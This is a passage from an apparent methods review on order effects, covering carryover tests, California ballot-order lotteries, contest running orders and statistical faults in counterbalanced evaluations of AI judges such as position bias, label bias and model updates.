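Selection causes a second problem, even if there is no gap. The first-period difference is part of the test statistic, so the test is most likely to reject when that difference is unusually high or low by chance. When it rejects, the analyst reports that difference with an ordinary confidence interval, which ignores how the difference was chosen.

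With values based on the welfare survey, the 95% intervals from the two-stage procedure contain the true effect 92.4% of the time when there is no carryover gap, but only 43.3% of the time when the gap is 0.19 points. The test would miss a gap of that size in almost two out of three surveys, and the pooled estimate would then be wrong by nearly three of its own standard errors.

When Liu and Zhang simulated a gap of 0.119 points, taken from another set of surveys, coverage fell to about 37% as the sample grew and then recovered. With 2,879 respondents, the procedure was reliable because it used only the first period more than 99% of the time. An analyst who plans to use the first period in that case doesn't need the test.

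### Sensitivity analysis and eight reanalysed papers

Liu and Zhang recommend reporting how large the carryover gap would have to be to change the conclusion. If the estimate divided by its standard error is z, the smallest gap that would make the result non-significant at the 5% level is

2(1 − 1.96/|z|) times the estimate.

Suppose the estimate of 0.8 in the example has a standard error of 0.2, so z is 4. To undermine the conclusion that A scores higher, the gap would have to be 1.02 times the estimate, or about 0.82 points. The real gap is 0.6, so that conclusion is safe, but the estimate is still far too large. The analysis can therefore support a claim about which answer is better without showing that the estimated size of the difference is accurate.

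To see which gaps are realistic, Liu and Zhang examined 33 papers with designs of this kind. Fourteen gave everyone the same first condition, so the problem of unequal sequences didn't arise. They could not reconstruct the comparison for another eleven, most often because the published data lacked something essential, such as the order of the conditions. Six of the remaining eight had a significant pooled estimate. They added two methodological papers to these six, one of which contained the welfare survey, for a total of eight papers with 25 significant comparisons.

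On average, the estimated gap was 0.35 times the pooled effect, and it would have taken a gap of 1.17 times the effect to overturn the result. The average gap puts the pooled estimate off by about 18% of its own size. In five of the eight papers, the average gap made the pooled estimate too small. Liu and Zhang also cite a meta-analysis by Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, who found effects about 20% smaller in experiments that measure people repeatedly.

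These results are reassuring about the direction of the effects, but the analysis included only significant effects, so it excluded any that carryover had shrunk to insignificance. The estimated gaps are also very imprecise, for the same reason that the carryover test is weak. In the welfare survey, the gap was 0.02 points with a standard error of about 0.12. Noise this large tends to inflate the average of 0.35, because that average ignores the signs of the gaps.

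In one of the eight papers, which had only 24 respondents per comparison, the average estimated gap (0.52 times the effect) was larger than the gap needed to overturn the result (0.43). But the estimated gap was in the opposite direction, so correcting for it would make the effect larger.

These papers are all about political and social attitudes. To find a plausible gap for people rating AI answers, an auditor needs a pilot study in which some raters see only one condition.

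### Left-right order and carryover in survey choices

When each task shows new items, a permutation test can look for order effects and carryover without a rater ever seeing the same pair twice. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, developed such tests for surveys that ask people to choose between two invented profiles with random attributes. They applied them to two existing surveys:

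- In the first, 1,396 Americans each saw five pairs of immigrants and chose which one they would rather see admitted to the United States. The profiles had nine attributes, including profession and country of origin.
- In the second, 1,583 people each chose between ten pairs of political candidates described by 13 attributes. Half of the pairs were candidates for Congress and half for president.

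The null hypothesis for left-right order is that swapping the two profiles never changes the chance that a given profile wins. To test it, Ham and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the choice from the attributes on each side. If order doesn't matter, being a doctor, for example, should help the left profile exactly as much as the right one. The test statistic sums the squared departures from this symmetry over all attributes and pairs of attributes.

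They then flipped a coin for every pair in the data. On heads, they swapped the two profiles and recoded the answer so that the same profile still won. They refitted the model to the new data and repeated the procedure many times to calculate a permutation p-value. The test is valid because the survey software drew both profiles from the same distribution, so each pair was as likely to appear in one order as in the other.

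The null hypothesis for carryover is that earlier profiles don't affect the choice between the current ones. Most tasks come both before and after another task, so Ham and colleagues separated the two roles. They kept the profiles and answers from the even-numbered tasks and redrew the profiles from the odd-numbered tasks by the survey's rules. The statistic measures whether the attributes in one task change the weight people give to attributes in the next. For example, someone who has just relied heavily on profession might pay more attention to country of origin. Ham and colleagues also tested for fatigue by shuffling the task numbers within each respondent.

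| p-values | Left-right order | Carryover | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Candidates | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.66 |

None of the six tests showed a significant effect. For the candidates, the order test used only the pairs for Congress, while the other two used all ten tasks.

The survey randomized the earlier profiles, so a rejection in the carryover test would be easier to interpret than the gap Li and Ding found in AI judges' verdicts.

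The tests may still have missed some effects. The order statistic has no term for the overall share of left-hand choices, so it could miss the simplest form of position bias, in which a respondent slightly favoured the left-hand option on every pair, whatever the attributes. A binomial test on the number of left-hand choices would be a better check. With the 6,980 choices in the immigration survey, it would detect a bias of t = 0.04 about nine times out of ten. The carryover statistic is similarly limited to the immediately preceding task and to interactions between attributes.

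### Order in preference data and labelling

Data from people comparing AI answers would most closely match the swap audits of AI judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) took human choices between pairs of responses and had three AI judges make the same comparisons, with the responses in random positions. The response that humans preferred was in the second position almost exactly 50% of the time. All three judges chose the second response significantly more often than the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time, so its t is below −0.2 by the first-slot identity.

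The even split shows that the human raters had little or no position bias (t close to zero) only if they saw the responses in the randomized positions. If someone shuffled the stored responses after the raters had voted, the split would be even no matter how biased they were. Even a rater who always picked the first response on the screen would end up with half of the choices in second place. The paper describes the positions as randomized "such that" humans prefer the second response half the time, which fits shuffling after the vote at least as well. The result for the AI judges doesn't have this problem, because they read the responses in the shuffled order.

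When raters label items one after another, their judgments can change along the way. One of the two annotators of antithesis called 5.6% of one group of examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. This change affects any claim about how many examples are annoying. It affects comparisons between kinds of examples less, because random order gives each kind the same chance of appearing early or late. But these comparisons measure the average difference over the whole session, so they may hide a change if the annotator became stricter about only one kind.

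The Estonian study had each annotator read the texts in a different random order. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of any one order, but some of their disagreement may come from what each had just read rather than from different opinions about a text.

Researchers can separate the effect of order from the effect of time spent on the task by adding a group for whom nothing changes. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) did this with people who corrected the boxes an AI model had drawn around faces in images. The model's accuracy changed between the first and second half of the session for two groups and stayed constant for a third, the baseline. A second experiment varied the accuracy between sessions instead.

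## Lotteries that set the order in elections and contests

Some elections and competitions set the order of candidates by lot, which lets researchers study order effects in decisions with real consequences. A voter's task is much like that of a rater who picks one item from a list, but many voters decide before they see the ballot, and many others go by party label. Ballots are also secret, so researchers see vote totals rather than individual choices. All voters in a district usually get the same order, so a million voters in a few dozen districts may provide only a few dozen independent observations of the effect of order.

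### California's alphabet lottery

Until 1975, California listed incumbents first in most statewide elections. The state's Supreme Court struck down both that rule and alphabetical order, and the legislature replaced them with a lottery, which Ho and Imai (2008) describe in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*. Officials put each letter of the alphabet in an identical capsule, shake the container and draw the letters one by one. They sort the candidates' names by this random alphabet for the first of 80 assembly districts, then rotate the order by one slot in each subsequent district.

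The draws seem to have been random. Ho and Imai compared 23 alphabets used since 1982 with simulated ones and found no sign of manipulation (p = 0.30). Officials also draw the letters after candidates have entered the race, so a party can't pick a candidate whose name suits the alphabet.

But one alphabet fixes the order in all 80 districts, so they are not independent draws. Suppose seven candidates have different initials. Each is equally likely to start in any of seven slots, and the starting slot determines every district in which that candidate comes first. A permutation test for one candidate therefore has only seven possible assignments, so its p-value can't be below 1/7, or about 0.14.

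District numbers run from north to south, so the ballot order set by a single draw can easily correlate with political geography. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush's vote share was about 9 percentage points higher in the districts where he was listed first than in those where he was listed last. An earlier study attributed this gap to ballot order, but Ho and Imai found almost the same pattern in the share of voters registered as Republicans, which ballot order could not have changed. When they compared the districts where Bush was listed first with all the others, the gap in his vote share was only 1 point and not significant.

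### The 2003 recall election

In 2003, 135 candidates ran to replace California's governor, and many counties needed several pages to list them. Ho and Imai (2006), in *Randomization Inference With Natural Experiments*, estimated how many votes a candidate gained from being on the first page. They used 121 areas with multi-page ballots. Each area was the part of an assembly district that lies in one county.

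For each candidate, they took the average vote share in areas where the candidate was on the first page and subtracted the average elsewhere. They drew 10,000 new alphabets and, for each one, sorted the names again, rotated them through the districts and split them into pages using each county's format. Under the sharp null, a candidate's vote shares stay the same under every alphabet, so each alphabet gives another value of this difference. The test assumes that counties didn't choose their page formats in response to the alphabet, which is plausible because the formats depended mostly on voting equipment.

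The one-sided p-value was below 0.1 for 59 candidates, all of them minor, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The 135 tests are not independent because they all rely on the same randomly drawn alphabet, so an unlucky draw could produce many small p-values at once. Reassuringly, the same tests showed no such excess for the number of registered voters, the share of men or the Republican vote in 2002, none of which page placement could affect.

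With this method, we can learn little from one election about how much the leading candidates gain from being on the first page. The table shows 90% intervals for that gain, in percentage points. The last column adjusts for area characteristics such as party registration and income.

| Candidate | Ordinary regression | Redrawn alphabets | Redrawn alphabets, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzenegger | 1.1 to 9.6 | −23.7 to 19.9 | −6.4 to 6.9 |
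| Bustamante | −8.5 to 0.5 | −20.1 to 20.3 | −5.9 to 5.6 |
| McClintock | 0.5 to 3.1 | −3.5 to 6.4 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

The regression, which treats the areas as independent, seems to show that Arnold Schwarzenegger gained votes from being listed on the first page. An analysis based on the actual lottery doesn't support that conclusion, but it doesn't rule out a gain, since the adjusted interval still includes a gain of 6 points. The intervals computed by redrawing the alphabet also assume that the effect was the same in every area. For 17 candidates, the data were too weak to give an interval.

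### General elections, primaries and nonpartisan contests

Ho and Imai covered more draws by combining results for 473 candidates in 80 statewide contests from 1978 to 2002. The table shows the average gain in percentage points from being listed first rather than in any other position, with standard errors in parentheses. In primaries, the gain is measured as a share of the party's own vote.

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
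|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 (0.46) | 1.89 (0.32) |
| Republicans | −0.06 (0.53) | 2.16 (0.46) |
| Minor parties | 0.16 to 0.56 | 0.40 to 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 (0.30) | 3.44 (0.78) |

Order seems to matter more when voters have little other information to help them choose. This resembles the finding that AI judges rely more on position when the answers are close. Party labels distinguish the candidates in a general election but not in a primary. However, the only nonpartisan office in the data was the state's education superintendent, so the larger effects for that office could be due to the missing party labels or to voters knowing less about the office. In 7 of the 59 primaries, the gain from being listed first could have been larger than the winner's margin over the runner-up.

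Other researchers disagree about the major parties. *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, which covers 402 candidates in 76 statewide contests in California, reports a small advantage for the first slot regardless of the method of analysis. Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, found little systematic evidence of an order effect in the 1998 general election. These results may be compatible, because the standard errors in the table are large enough to allow a gain of nearly 1 point for either major party. Those standard errors also depend on assumptions about how districts differ. Each election had only one lottery draw, so Ho and Imai had to borrow a variance method from survey sampling that makes those assumptions.

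### Local elections

California's local elections use the random alphabet without rotation, so everyone voting in a contest sees the same order. Researchers therefore have to compare many contests. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) studied 7,846 elections for city councils and for school and college boards. Candidates in the first slot won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if order had no effect (some contests fill several seats). Incumbents held 35.0% of first slots, close to the 34.2% expected from a random draw.

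In 1,717 of these contests, two candidates competed for one seat, like the two answers in a pairwise audit. The random alphabet gave each candidate in a pair an equal chance of being listed first, so the first-slot identity applies. The candidate listed first won 912 contests, or 53.1%, which gives a t of about 0.06.

Meredith and Salant found that when voters could choose several candidates, those in the second slot were about 7 points less likely to win. One common explanation of order effects is that voters choose the first acceptable name they read. But a voter who picked the first name would still have a vote left for the second, so the second slot should do as well as the first. The explanation is therefore incomplete, unless many voters didn't know that they had more than one vote.

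*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, October 2025) extended the work to 29,076 local elections from 1995 to 2021. Its data come from the same archive, so it is not an independent replication. Candidates in the first slot received 33% of the vote on average and the others 22.9%, but most of this gap arises because candidates in small contests have both a larger share of the vote and a better chance of being listed first. Suppose order has no effect, and one contest has two equally popular candidates while another has five. The two first-slot candidates average 35% of the vote (the mean of 50% and 20%) and the other five average 26%, a gap of 9 points. After adjusting for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues found that the first slot added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning.

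Among candidates who were not incumbents, the first slot helped some groups more than others:

| Group | Gain in vote share (points) |
|---|---|
| Non-white candidates | 1.9 |
| White candidates | 1.2 |
| Women | 1.5 |
| Men | 1.3 |

The difference by ethnicity was significant (p = 0.008), but the difference by gender was not. The ethnic gap was largest in the least Democratic counties (about 3 points for non-white candidates versus 1 point for white candidates) and negligible in the most Democratic ones.

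The lottery randomized who came first but not the candidates' ethnicity, so it doesn't explain this gap. Non-white candidates may run for different offices or have less money for publicity. Freeder and colleagues also used software to infer ethnicity from names, which introduces errors. Their finer breakdowns, by gender and type of election year, are less convincing. The ethnic gap was mainly among women in presidential election years (3.4 points, against 0.6 among men) and mainly among men in midterm years (2.0 points, against 0.8 among women). Such an inconsistent pattern may well be due to chance.

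The standard errors may also be too small, because Freeder and colleagues treat contests as independent when all contests on the same date use the same alphabet. If S comes before A in the draw, every Sanchez is ahead of every Adams that day. This could matter most for comparisons between ethnic groups, because surnames in different groups tend to start with different letters. A permutation test would solve the problem by redrawing one alphabet per date and working out who would have come first in each contest.

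### When voters rank the candidates

When voters rank candidates instead of choosing one, an analyst has to decide which feature of the ranking to study. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) uses a candidate's average rank and the chance that a voter ranks the candidate at all. The effect of a ballot slot may also depend on the order of the other names, so the estimand has to average over those orders. With ten candidates, comparing one slot with each of the other nine under every order of the remaining names involves 9 × 9!, or 3,265,920, combinations.

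Another estimand is how often each pattern of ranks appears on the ballot, regardless of who the candidates are. Some voters, for example, number the names 1, 2, 3, 4 from top to bottom. If each voter gets a separate random order of four candidates, and order doesn't affect how people rank them, all 24 sequences of ranks from top to bottom are equally likely, whatever the voters prefer. This extends the first-slot share from pairs to rankings.

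Atsusaka tried both approaches in surveys about the 2022 elections in Alaska and Oakland, with candidates in random order. Of 264 average effects of a slot on a candidate, 240 were not significant. But in Alaska the sequences were far from equally likely, and 1, 2, 3, 4 was especially common. Respondents answered twice, and at most 3% saw the same order both times, but 31% gave the same sequence both times for the House race and 37% for the Senate race.

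These results are compatible. If a tenth of respondents number the names from top to bottom, being listed first improves a candidate's average rank by only 0.2 places. With 354 respondents in Alaska, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.14, so a test of one candidate would usually fail to detect it. The test of sequences combines evidence from all the candidates.

Alaska rotates the order of candidates on its real ballots across 40 districts, but the first district uses alphabetical order, so there is no lottery. By comparing districts, Atsusaka estimates that voters numbering candidates from top to bottom may account for 0.6% to 3% of ballots in the 2022 Senate election. That estimate assumes the districts are otherwise comparable, and a permutation test would have no random draw to repeat.

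### Running orders in contests

A "draw" in a contest may not make the order independent of ability, so contests need checking too. *Taste or Strategy?* (2026) describes how figure skating sets its starting order. Some competitions use an open draw for the first segment, while others use reverse ranking or draw within groups so that higher-ranked skaters go later. In the second segment, the leaders from the first go last. Without an open draw, later skaters would tend to score higher even with perfect judging.

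The Sibelius Violin Competition's *The Numerical Order of The Competitors Has Been Drawn* (2025) describes two draws. The first gave each of the 42 violinists a number, and the second was to choose who would play first, with the rest following in numerical order. Like California's rotation, the second draw changes where the order begins but not who follows whom.

Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, studied the Eurovision finals from 2009 to 2012, when a random draw set the running order. Producers have chosen the order since 2013. Later performers ranked higher with television voters (correlation 0.21, one-sided p = 0.020) and perhaps with professional juries (0.14, p = 0.081). The 101 performances come from only four draws, but each draw shuffled about 25 acts, and a normal approximation to redrawing the order within each year gives almost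 the same p-values.

They found stronger evidence in New Wave, a contest for young singers that also draws its order by lot. Judges there hold up a score right after each performance. In a field of 16, going last instead of first raised a singer's rank by almost three places. The correlation in the 2013 contest was suspiciously strong, at 0.62. Without that year, the overall correlation falls from 0.19 to 0.15 but remains significant.

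Even when the order is drawn fairly, a link between position and score doesn't prove that the judges are biased. Later singers can watch earlier ones and may try harder, so they may perform better. This problem doesn't arise when AI judges or human raters score written answers, because the answers are already fixed.

Randomly drawn orders can also show how a biased verdict affects careers. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* reports that the first musicians to perform were less likely to rank near the top, and those who performed on the fifth day were more likely to. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours used the random order of pianists in eleven of these competitions to separate the effect of a high score on a pianist's career from the effect of ability. This method works only if a pianist's slot affects their career solely through the competition result.

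A lottery gives everyone the same chance of getting a good slot, as *Save the last dance for me* (2005) points out, but the slot still carries an advantage. Researchers can't rerun an election with a different ballot order, as an auditor can rerun an AI judge with a different presentation order. Meredith and Salant's local results imply that the first slot turns about one in ten losses into a win, but they don't show which winners would have lost in another slot.

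## Faults in how counterbalanced evaluations are run

An auditor can show an AI judge the items in any order, as often as the budget allows. But the evaluation also depends on prompts, a rubric, a scoring rule, a program that reads the verdicts, and a model hosted on someone else's servers. A fault in any of these can spoil the results, even if the design is sound.

### How two current evaluations set the order

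The benchmark Arena-Hard v2.0 ranks language models by having a judge compare their answers with a baseline model's. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), the judge sees every pair in both orders and gives one of five verdicts each time. A slight preference counts as one win, a strong preference counts as three, and a tie gives each model half a win.

When a strong preference counts as three wins and a slight preference counts as one, a judge that picks the first slot in both orders doesn't always produce a draw. If the judge strongly prefers X when X comes first and slightly prefers Y when Y comes first, X gets three wins and Y gets one. This may be reasonable, because the stronger verdict may reflect quality, but the final score doesn't show that the judge picked the first slot both times.

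In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a stored seed to draw a random order for each of 1,850 pairs, so anyone can reproduce the draw. They also showed the language-model judges every pair in the reverse order. JEV, a judge that returns probabilities instead of text, changed its choice on 95 pairs, or about 5%.

### Many respondents, few paraphrases

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied surveys in which a language model simulates many consumers deciding whether to buy a product. They wrote several paraphrases of each message and showed the same paraphrases to every simulated consumer. To see how often standard tests give false positives, they split 50 paraphrases of a message about buying sneakers in half and compared the halves as if they were different messages.

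The sign test counts how many consumers prefer each message, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of their preferences. Both should have falsely found a difference 5% of the time, but in some settings they did so more than 80% of the time. These tests treat consumers as independent, but an inviting phrase shifts nearly all their preferences in the same direction. If the results of any two consumers have a correlation of 0.3, a nominal 5% test rejects a true null about 62% of the time with 50 consumers and 87% with 500. Adding consumers makes the problem worse because the number of paraphrases stays the same.

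Helm and Priebe's alternative treats the paraphrase as the unit:

1. For each numbered pair of paraphrases, one from each message, average the difference in "yes" rates over all consumers.
2. Average these differences to get the test statistic.
3. Flip the sign of each paraphrase's difference at random, recompute the statistic, and repeat many times.
4. The p-value is the share of redraws at least as far from zero as the real result.

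With 50 consumers and five paraphrases per message, the sign test rejected a true null hypothesis in 35% to 71% of samples for the nine models whose answers varied, while the sign-flip test rejected it in 2% to 7%.

The sign-flip test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if consumers have no preference between the messages, swapping the message labels within any pair of paraphrases does not change the distribution of the differences. Splitting one set of paraphrases at random guarantees this. When one message is about sneakers and the other is about boots, no random draw guarantees it, so the surveyor has to assume that neither set of paraphrases happens to be more inviting. The paper's formal model obscures this issue because it gives both messages the same wording effect in each pair, and that effect would cancel in the difference. But the false positives arise because the two halves have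 different wordings.

Five paraphrases are also too few for a two-sided test at the 5% level. They allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the exact p-value can't be below 2/32, or 6.25%. The paper still reports rejections with five paraphrases, in up to 67% of samples when comparing sneakers with boots. Under its algorithm, these rejections can occur only when the random redraws include the two most extreme patterns less often than expected. The test needs at least six paraphrases, and Helm and Priebe rightly recommend using calls for more paraphrases instead of more repeats.

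An order audit has the same fault if it draws one order per prompt template but treats every verdict as independent.

### A fresh setting for each item

The simplest way to avoid this fault is to randomize the order separately for each question. Suppose a system's win rate is 60% when averaged over both orders, and the judge picks whichever answer comes first on 30% of questions and the same answer in both orders on the rest. If a single coin flip sets the system's position for the whole run, its win rate will be either 75% or 45%, however many questions there are. With a separate flip for each of 400 questions, the win rate averages 60% and the flips add a standard error of only 1.4 points.

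The same reasoning applies to other arbitrary settings, such as the worked examples in a prompt. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared using one setting for a whole run with drawing a new one for each question. Drawing a new one reduced the correlation between questions from 0.457 to 0.119 on Hellaswag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and from 0.177 to 0.091 on Winogrande, another benchmark. The paper's method needed about 3 runs instead of 6.5 to bring the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 points. However, the 6.5-run method also varied only one kind of setting, so the saving comes from two changes at once.

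Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for the error from holding a setting fixed, and adding items makes them narrower without making them more accurate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimates that nominal 95% intervals covered the target only 80% of the time in a safety classification task and 49% of the time in an ideology rating task.

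The choice of judge is another such setting. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five judges score conversations by three models. When one judge scored everything, differences in leniency between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score. Drawing a judge at random for each conversation turns this into noise that shrinks as the number of conversations grows. Taking the judges in turn removes it from the average entirely:

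| Assignment of judges to N conversations | Variance, apart from differences between questions |
|---|---|
| Random judge each time | (g + b + e)/N |
| Judges in turn | (g + e)/N |

Here g is the variance between a model's repeated conversations on the same question, b is the variance of judges' leniency, and e is the remaining noise. With five conversations per question, taking turns reduced the variance by about a third. Exact balance has the same advantage over coin flips when setting the order. But a fixed cycle can line up with a pattern in the list of questions, so shuffling the questions first is safer.

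### What to do when the winner changes with the order

Suppose a judge compares system X with a baseline on 100 pairs, in both orders. On 40 pairs, the same slot wins both times. X wins 42 of the other 60. There are several ways to report this:

| Rule for the 40 flipped pairs | Result for X |
|---|---|
| Average the two verdicts | 62% |
| Count each as a tie worth half a win | 62% |
| Report them separately | 42 wins, 18 losses, 40 flips |
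| Drop them | 70% |

The first two rules always give the same win rate when the judge has to name a winner, since a flipped pair gives each system one win out of two. That win rate also doesn't show the judge's bias, because it is 62% whether all 40 flipped pairs went to the first slot (t = 0.4) or half went to each slot (t = 0).

The choice of how to handle flipped pairs can change a ranking. Suppose system Z wins 58 of 90 consistent pairs and has 10 flipped pairs. Averaging puts Z ahead of X (63% to 62%), but dropping the flipped pairs puts X ahead (70% to 64%). Averaging pulls X's score toward 50% more than Z's because the judge was less consistent on X's pairs, and X may not be the cause of that inconsistency.

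If one answer in each pair is better and the consistent verdicts are right, X could have the better answer on 42% to 82% of all pairs. Averaging amounts to assuming that X is better on half of the flipped pairs, and dropping the flipped pairs amounts to assuming that X is better on 70% of them. The 70% assumption is usually harder to defend, because judges flip more often on close pairs.

Dropping pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped also exaggerates differences between systems if the flips are due to chance. A judge that picks system X with probability 0.7 from either slot picks X in both orders 49% of the time and the other system in both orders 9% of the time. X's win rate among consistent pairs is therefore 0.49/0.58, or 84%, although its true win rate with this judge is 70%.

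Scoring a flipped pair as a tie is convenient, but the judge may not consider the answers equal. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal how often a judge would declare a tie, because any tie rate below 100% could produce the same choices. When Zarei and colleagues offered an "Equal" option, the pairs that three judges called equal in both orders were noticeably more alike than the pairs they decided (similarity of 0.893 against 0.865). Under forced choice, flipped pairs had differed much less from the other pairs in similarity.

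When ties are allowed, a judge can call a pair a tie in one order and slightly prefer one item in the other order. Yorke counted such pairs as wins in the main analysis of GPT-4.1 as a judge. Counting them as ties instead made little difference compared with the judge's own noise. Rerunning the same setup changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts with the first rule and 19.3% with the second. The overall score moved by only about a point, because the changes went almost equally in both directions, but that was enough to rank the tested model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 in three identical runs.

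Combining orders can still make verdicts more accurate. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), one judge was right on 67.5% of single calls and gave different verdicts in the two orders on 42% of comparisons. For the other judge, the figures were 78.8% and 17%. Combining four calls per verdict raised accuracy to about 82% for both judges, though some of that gain may come from making more calls rather than from balancing the order. Disagreement between orders necessarily fell to zero, because combining the calls leaves only one verdict per comparison.

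An auditor should choose the rule before seeing the verdicts, and publish t and the share of flipped pairs next to the win rate.

### The order of scores and criteria in the rubric

Swapping the answers does not control for position bias in other lists in the prompt. A rubric may list the possible scores from 1 to 5, and a judge can favour a score because of its place in that list. The rubric may also list several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, and a criterion's place in the list can affect the score it receives.

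*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six open models for both kinds of bias. In the first test, every score appeared equally often in each of five positions, so a judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score in the last position 31.4% of the time and the one in the first position 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B chose each position about equally often.

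In the second experiment, the judges scored four or six criteria in one call, and the researchers varied the order of the criteria. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests, one for each combination of judge and criterion. The largest gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

Telling judges to ignore the order of the scores left the bias almost unchanged, but adding two worked examples to the prompt, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

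Balancing the order of the scores removes the average advantage of any position, but it improved agreement with human scores mainly for strongly biased judges. Balancing the order of the criteria detectably improved agreement in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. In both tests, random orders worked about as well as exactly balanced ones. Using three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from using ten. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of that gain, so most of it came from varying the order, not from making more calls.

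The order of the scores also affected which of four answers scored highest. The winner under a fixed order differed from the winner under balanced orders on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these differences may only come from breaking ties. The judges ran at temperature zero, so repeated calls in a fixed order mostly give the same whole-number score, and several answers can share the top score, while averages over different orders are rarely tied.

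The remedy is to randomize the order of answers, scores and criteria separately for each item. If the auditor uses rotations instead, adding the reverse of each rotation also cancels precedence cycles.

### Labels that move with the slot

When the first answer is always labeled "Assistant A", a swap audit measures only the combined effect of slot and label. Varying which label comes first separates them:

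| Label on the first answer | First slot wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 59% |
| B | 47% | 53% |
| Average | 53% | 56% |

In this made-up example, the usual audit uses only the first row, which gives a position bias of 0.18. Using both rows, the bias towards the first slot is 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06 and the bias towards the label A is 0.12, so most of the apparent position bias was a preference for the letter.

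To separate label bias from position bias, the auditor needs a second coin flip for each call to decide which answer gets which label. Changing only the style of the labels doesn't separate them. *Instance-level Randomization* replaces A, B, C and D with (1), (2), (3) and (4) in one of its changes, but the first option still has the first label. With the second flip, the program that reads the verdicts must match each label to the right answer, so it should store both flips with every verdict. A few pairs with one plainly bad answer can test the matching, because an error will make the bad answer win.

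### Verdicts missing in one order

A judge sometimes returns output the program can't read, and this can depend on the order of the answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge compared answers to 80 prompts ten times in each order. For one prompt, all ten verdicts were unreadable in one order, so that order had 79 items and the other had 80. Such a consistent failure is unlikely to be a random loss of data.

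Dropping unreadable verdicts can make a judge look position-biased when it isn't. Suppose a judge compares u and v on 100 pairs, each shown in both orders. Order never affects the verdict, and each system wins 50 pairs. When v comes first, 10 of the verdicts for u are unreadable. Among the readable verdicts, u wins 50% of the time from the first slot and 40 out of 90 times (44.4%) from the second, so t seems to be 0.056. Dropping both verdicts for those 10 pairs gives the correct t of zero, but lowers u's overall win rate from 50% to 44.4%.

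The auditor can avoid guessing by calculating the most extreme results that the missing verdicts allow. Here, u's win rate from the second slot would be 40% if u lost all 10 missing comparisons and 50% if it won them all. So t is between 0 and 0.10, and u's order-averaged win rate is between 45% and 50%. In general, if an audit runs n pairs in both orders and m verdicts are missing, the bounds on t are m/n apart and the bounds on the win rate are m/(2n) apart. These bounds hold for the audited pairs regardless of why verdicts are missing. For a larger population, the auditor has to add the usual margin of error at each end.

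With one random order per pair, the bounds on t are 2m/n apart. The auditor can still drop the unreadable verdicts from a permutation test if the sharp null also includes the assumption that order doesn't affect which verdicts are readable. As with ties, the auditor should then compare the rate of unreadable verdicts between the two orders.

Current evaluations differ in how they handle such failures. Yorke compares only prompts with readable verdicts in both orders of every run involved. This excludes few prompts, because 16,996 of 17,000 calls succeeded and 496 of the 500 prompts were complete in all 17 runs. Li, Miao and colleagues count invalid outputs as errors when they calculate accuracy. They never repair these outputs, and they retry only when the connection fails, up to three attempts. Retrying until the judge gives a readable verdict is riskier, because it measures how the judge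 behaves when it follows the format rather than how it normally behaves.

### Models that change during a study

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much scores can change when a provider replaces a model. Twelve judges scored the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The study compared five pairs of older and newer models:

| Older and newer model | Change in average score |
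|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were statistically significant in a permutation test, even after correction for multiple comparisons. If a script scored every essay in one order with Sonnet 4.5 and in the other order with Sonnet 4.6, the model update alone would create an apparent order effect of 133 points.

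The table compares named versions chosen for the study, so it shows how much damage an unnoticed update could do, but not how often such updates happen. During the study, the provider withdrew access to one judge, Sonnet 4, between the Portuguese and English essays. Sunkavalli noticed because each judge had to rescore 12 fixed essays at intervals, and Sonnet 4 refused all 12 requests. A refusal is easy to spot, so this doesn't show that 12 essays would be enough to reveal a silent update.

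The study estimated the power of a test that scores the same essays before and after an update and compares the paired scores. With 20 essays, the test would detect each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change would take about 100 essays. An auditor should therefore choose the number of essays based on the smallest change that would matter, which for an order effect may be much smaller than 133 points.

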